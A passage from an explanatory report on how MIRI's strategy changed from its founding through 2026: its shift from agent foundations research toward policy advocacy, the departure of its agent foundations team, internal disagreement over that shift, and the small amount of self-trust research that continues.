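MIRI has changed direction several times. According to its 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2013 it made agent foundations its focus, a field that includes the work on self-trust. From 2017 to 2020 it prioritized new projects that involved more engineering, which Nate Soares said in December 2020 had largely failed.

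In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication first, and its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI changed course because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and held that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent.

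The agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that this type of research would yield significant results soon enough. It had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's sponsorship.

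Not everyone agreed with the new priorities. In a note to the strategy update, Lisa Thiergart argued that MIRI's comparative advantage was still research, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. A reader of the announcement about the team asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development wouldn't support the research that a pause would make time for. Someone from MIRI replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was glad agent foundations existed, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in that field to keep supporting it.

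MIRI's decision reflects a forecast about time, not a criticism of the theorems. The forecast deserves some weight because it came from people who knew the work well and had good reason to want it to succeed. But it predates AI systems that can do much of the mathematics. The research may now have better prospects than MIRI expected if the slow part was finding proofs, though the prospects have improved less if it was finding the right concepts, which is closer to Demski's experience.

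By the end of 2024, MIRI described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public and trying to mobilise a response (MIRI, 2024). In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a commentary on AI news with daily digests and a podcast. AI StopWatch also covers subjects such as jobs, robots and privacy, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those will take more interest in the long-term risks (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

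A few people still research self-trust. Garrabrant's former colleague Sam Eisenstat has developed a theory of concepts called condensation. Demski hopes it will help researchers define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that still makes sense when an AI changes its concepts. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a conference on the mathematics of agency, the third in a series, to be held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 with about 35 participants.

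Demski trained four people in this work through a project in spring 2025. Two of them co-wrote the paper on trust, and the weekly meetings continued after the project ended. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, grants and donations paid for Demski's research in 2025 and 2026, and Demski was looking for funding for 2027.
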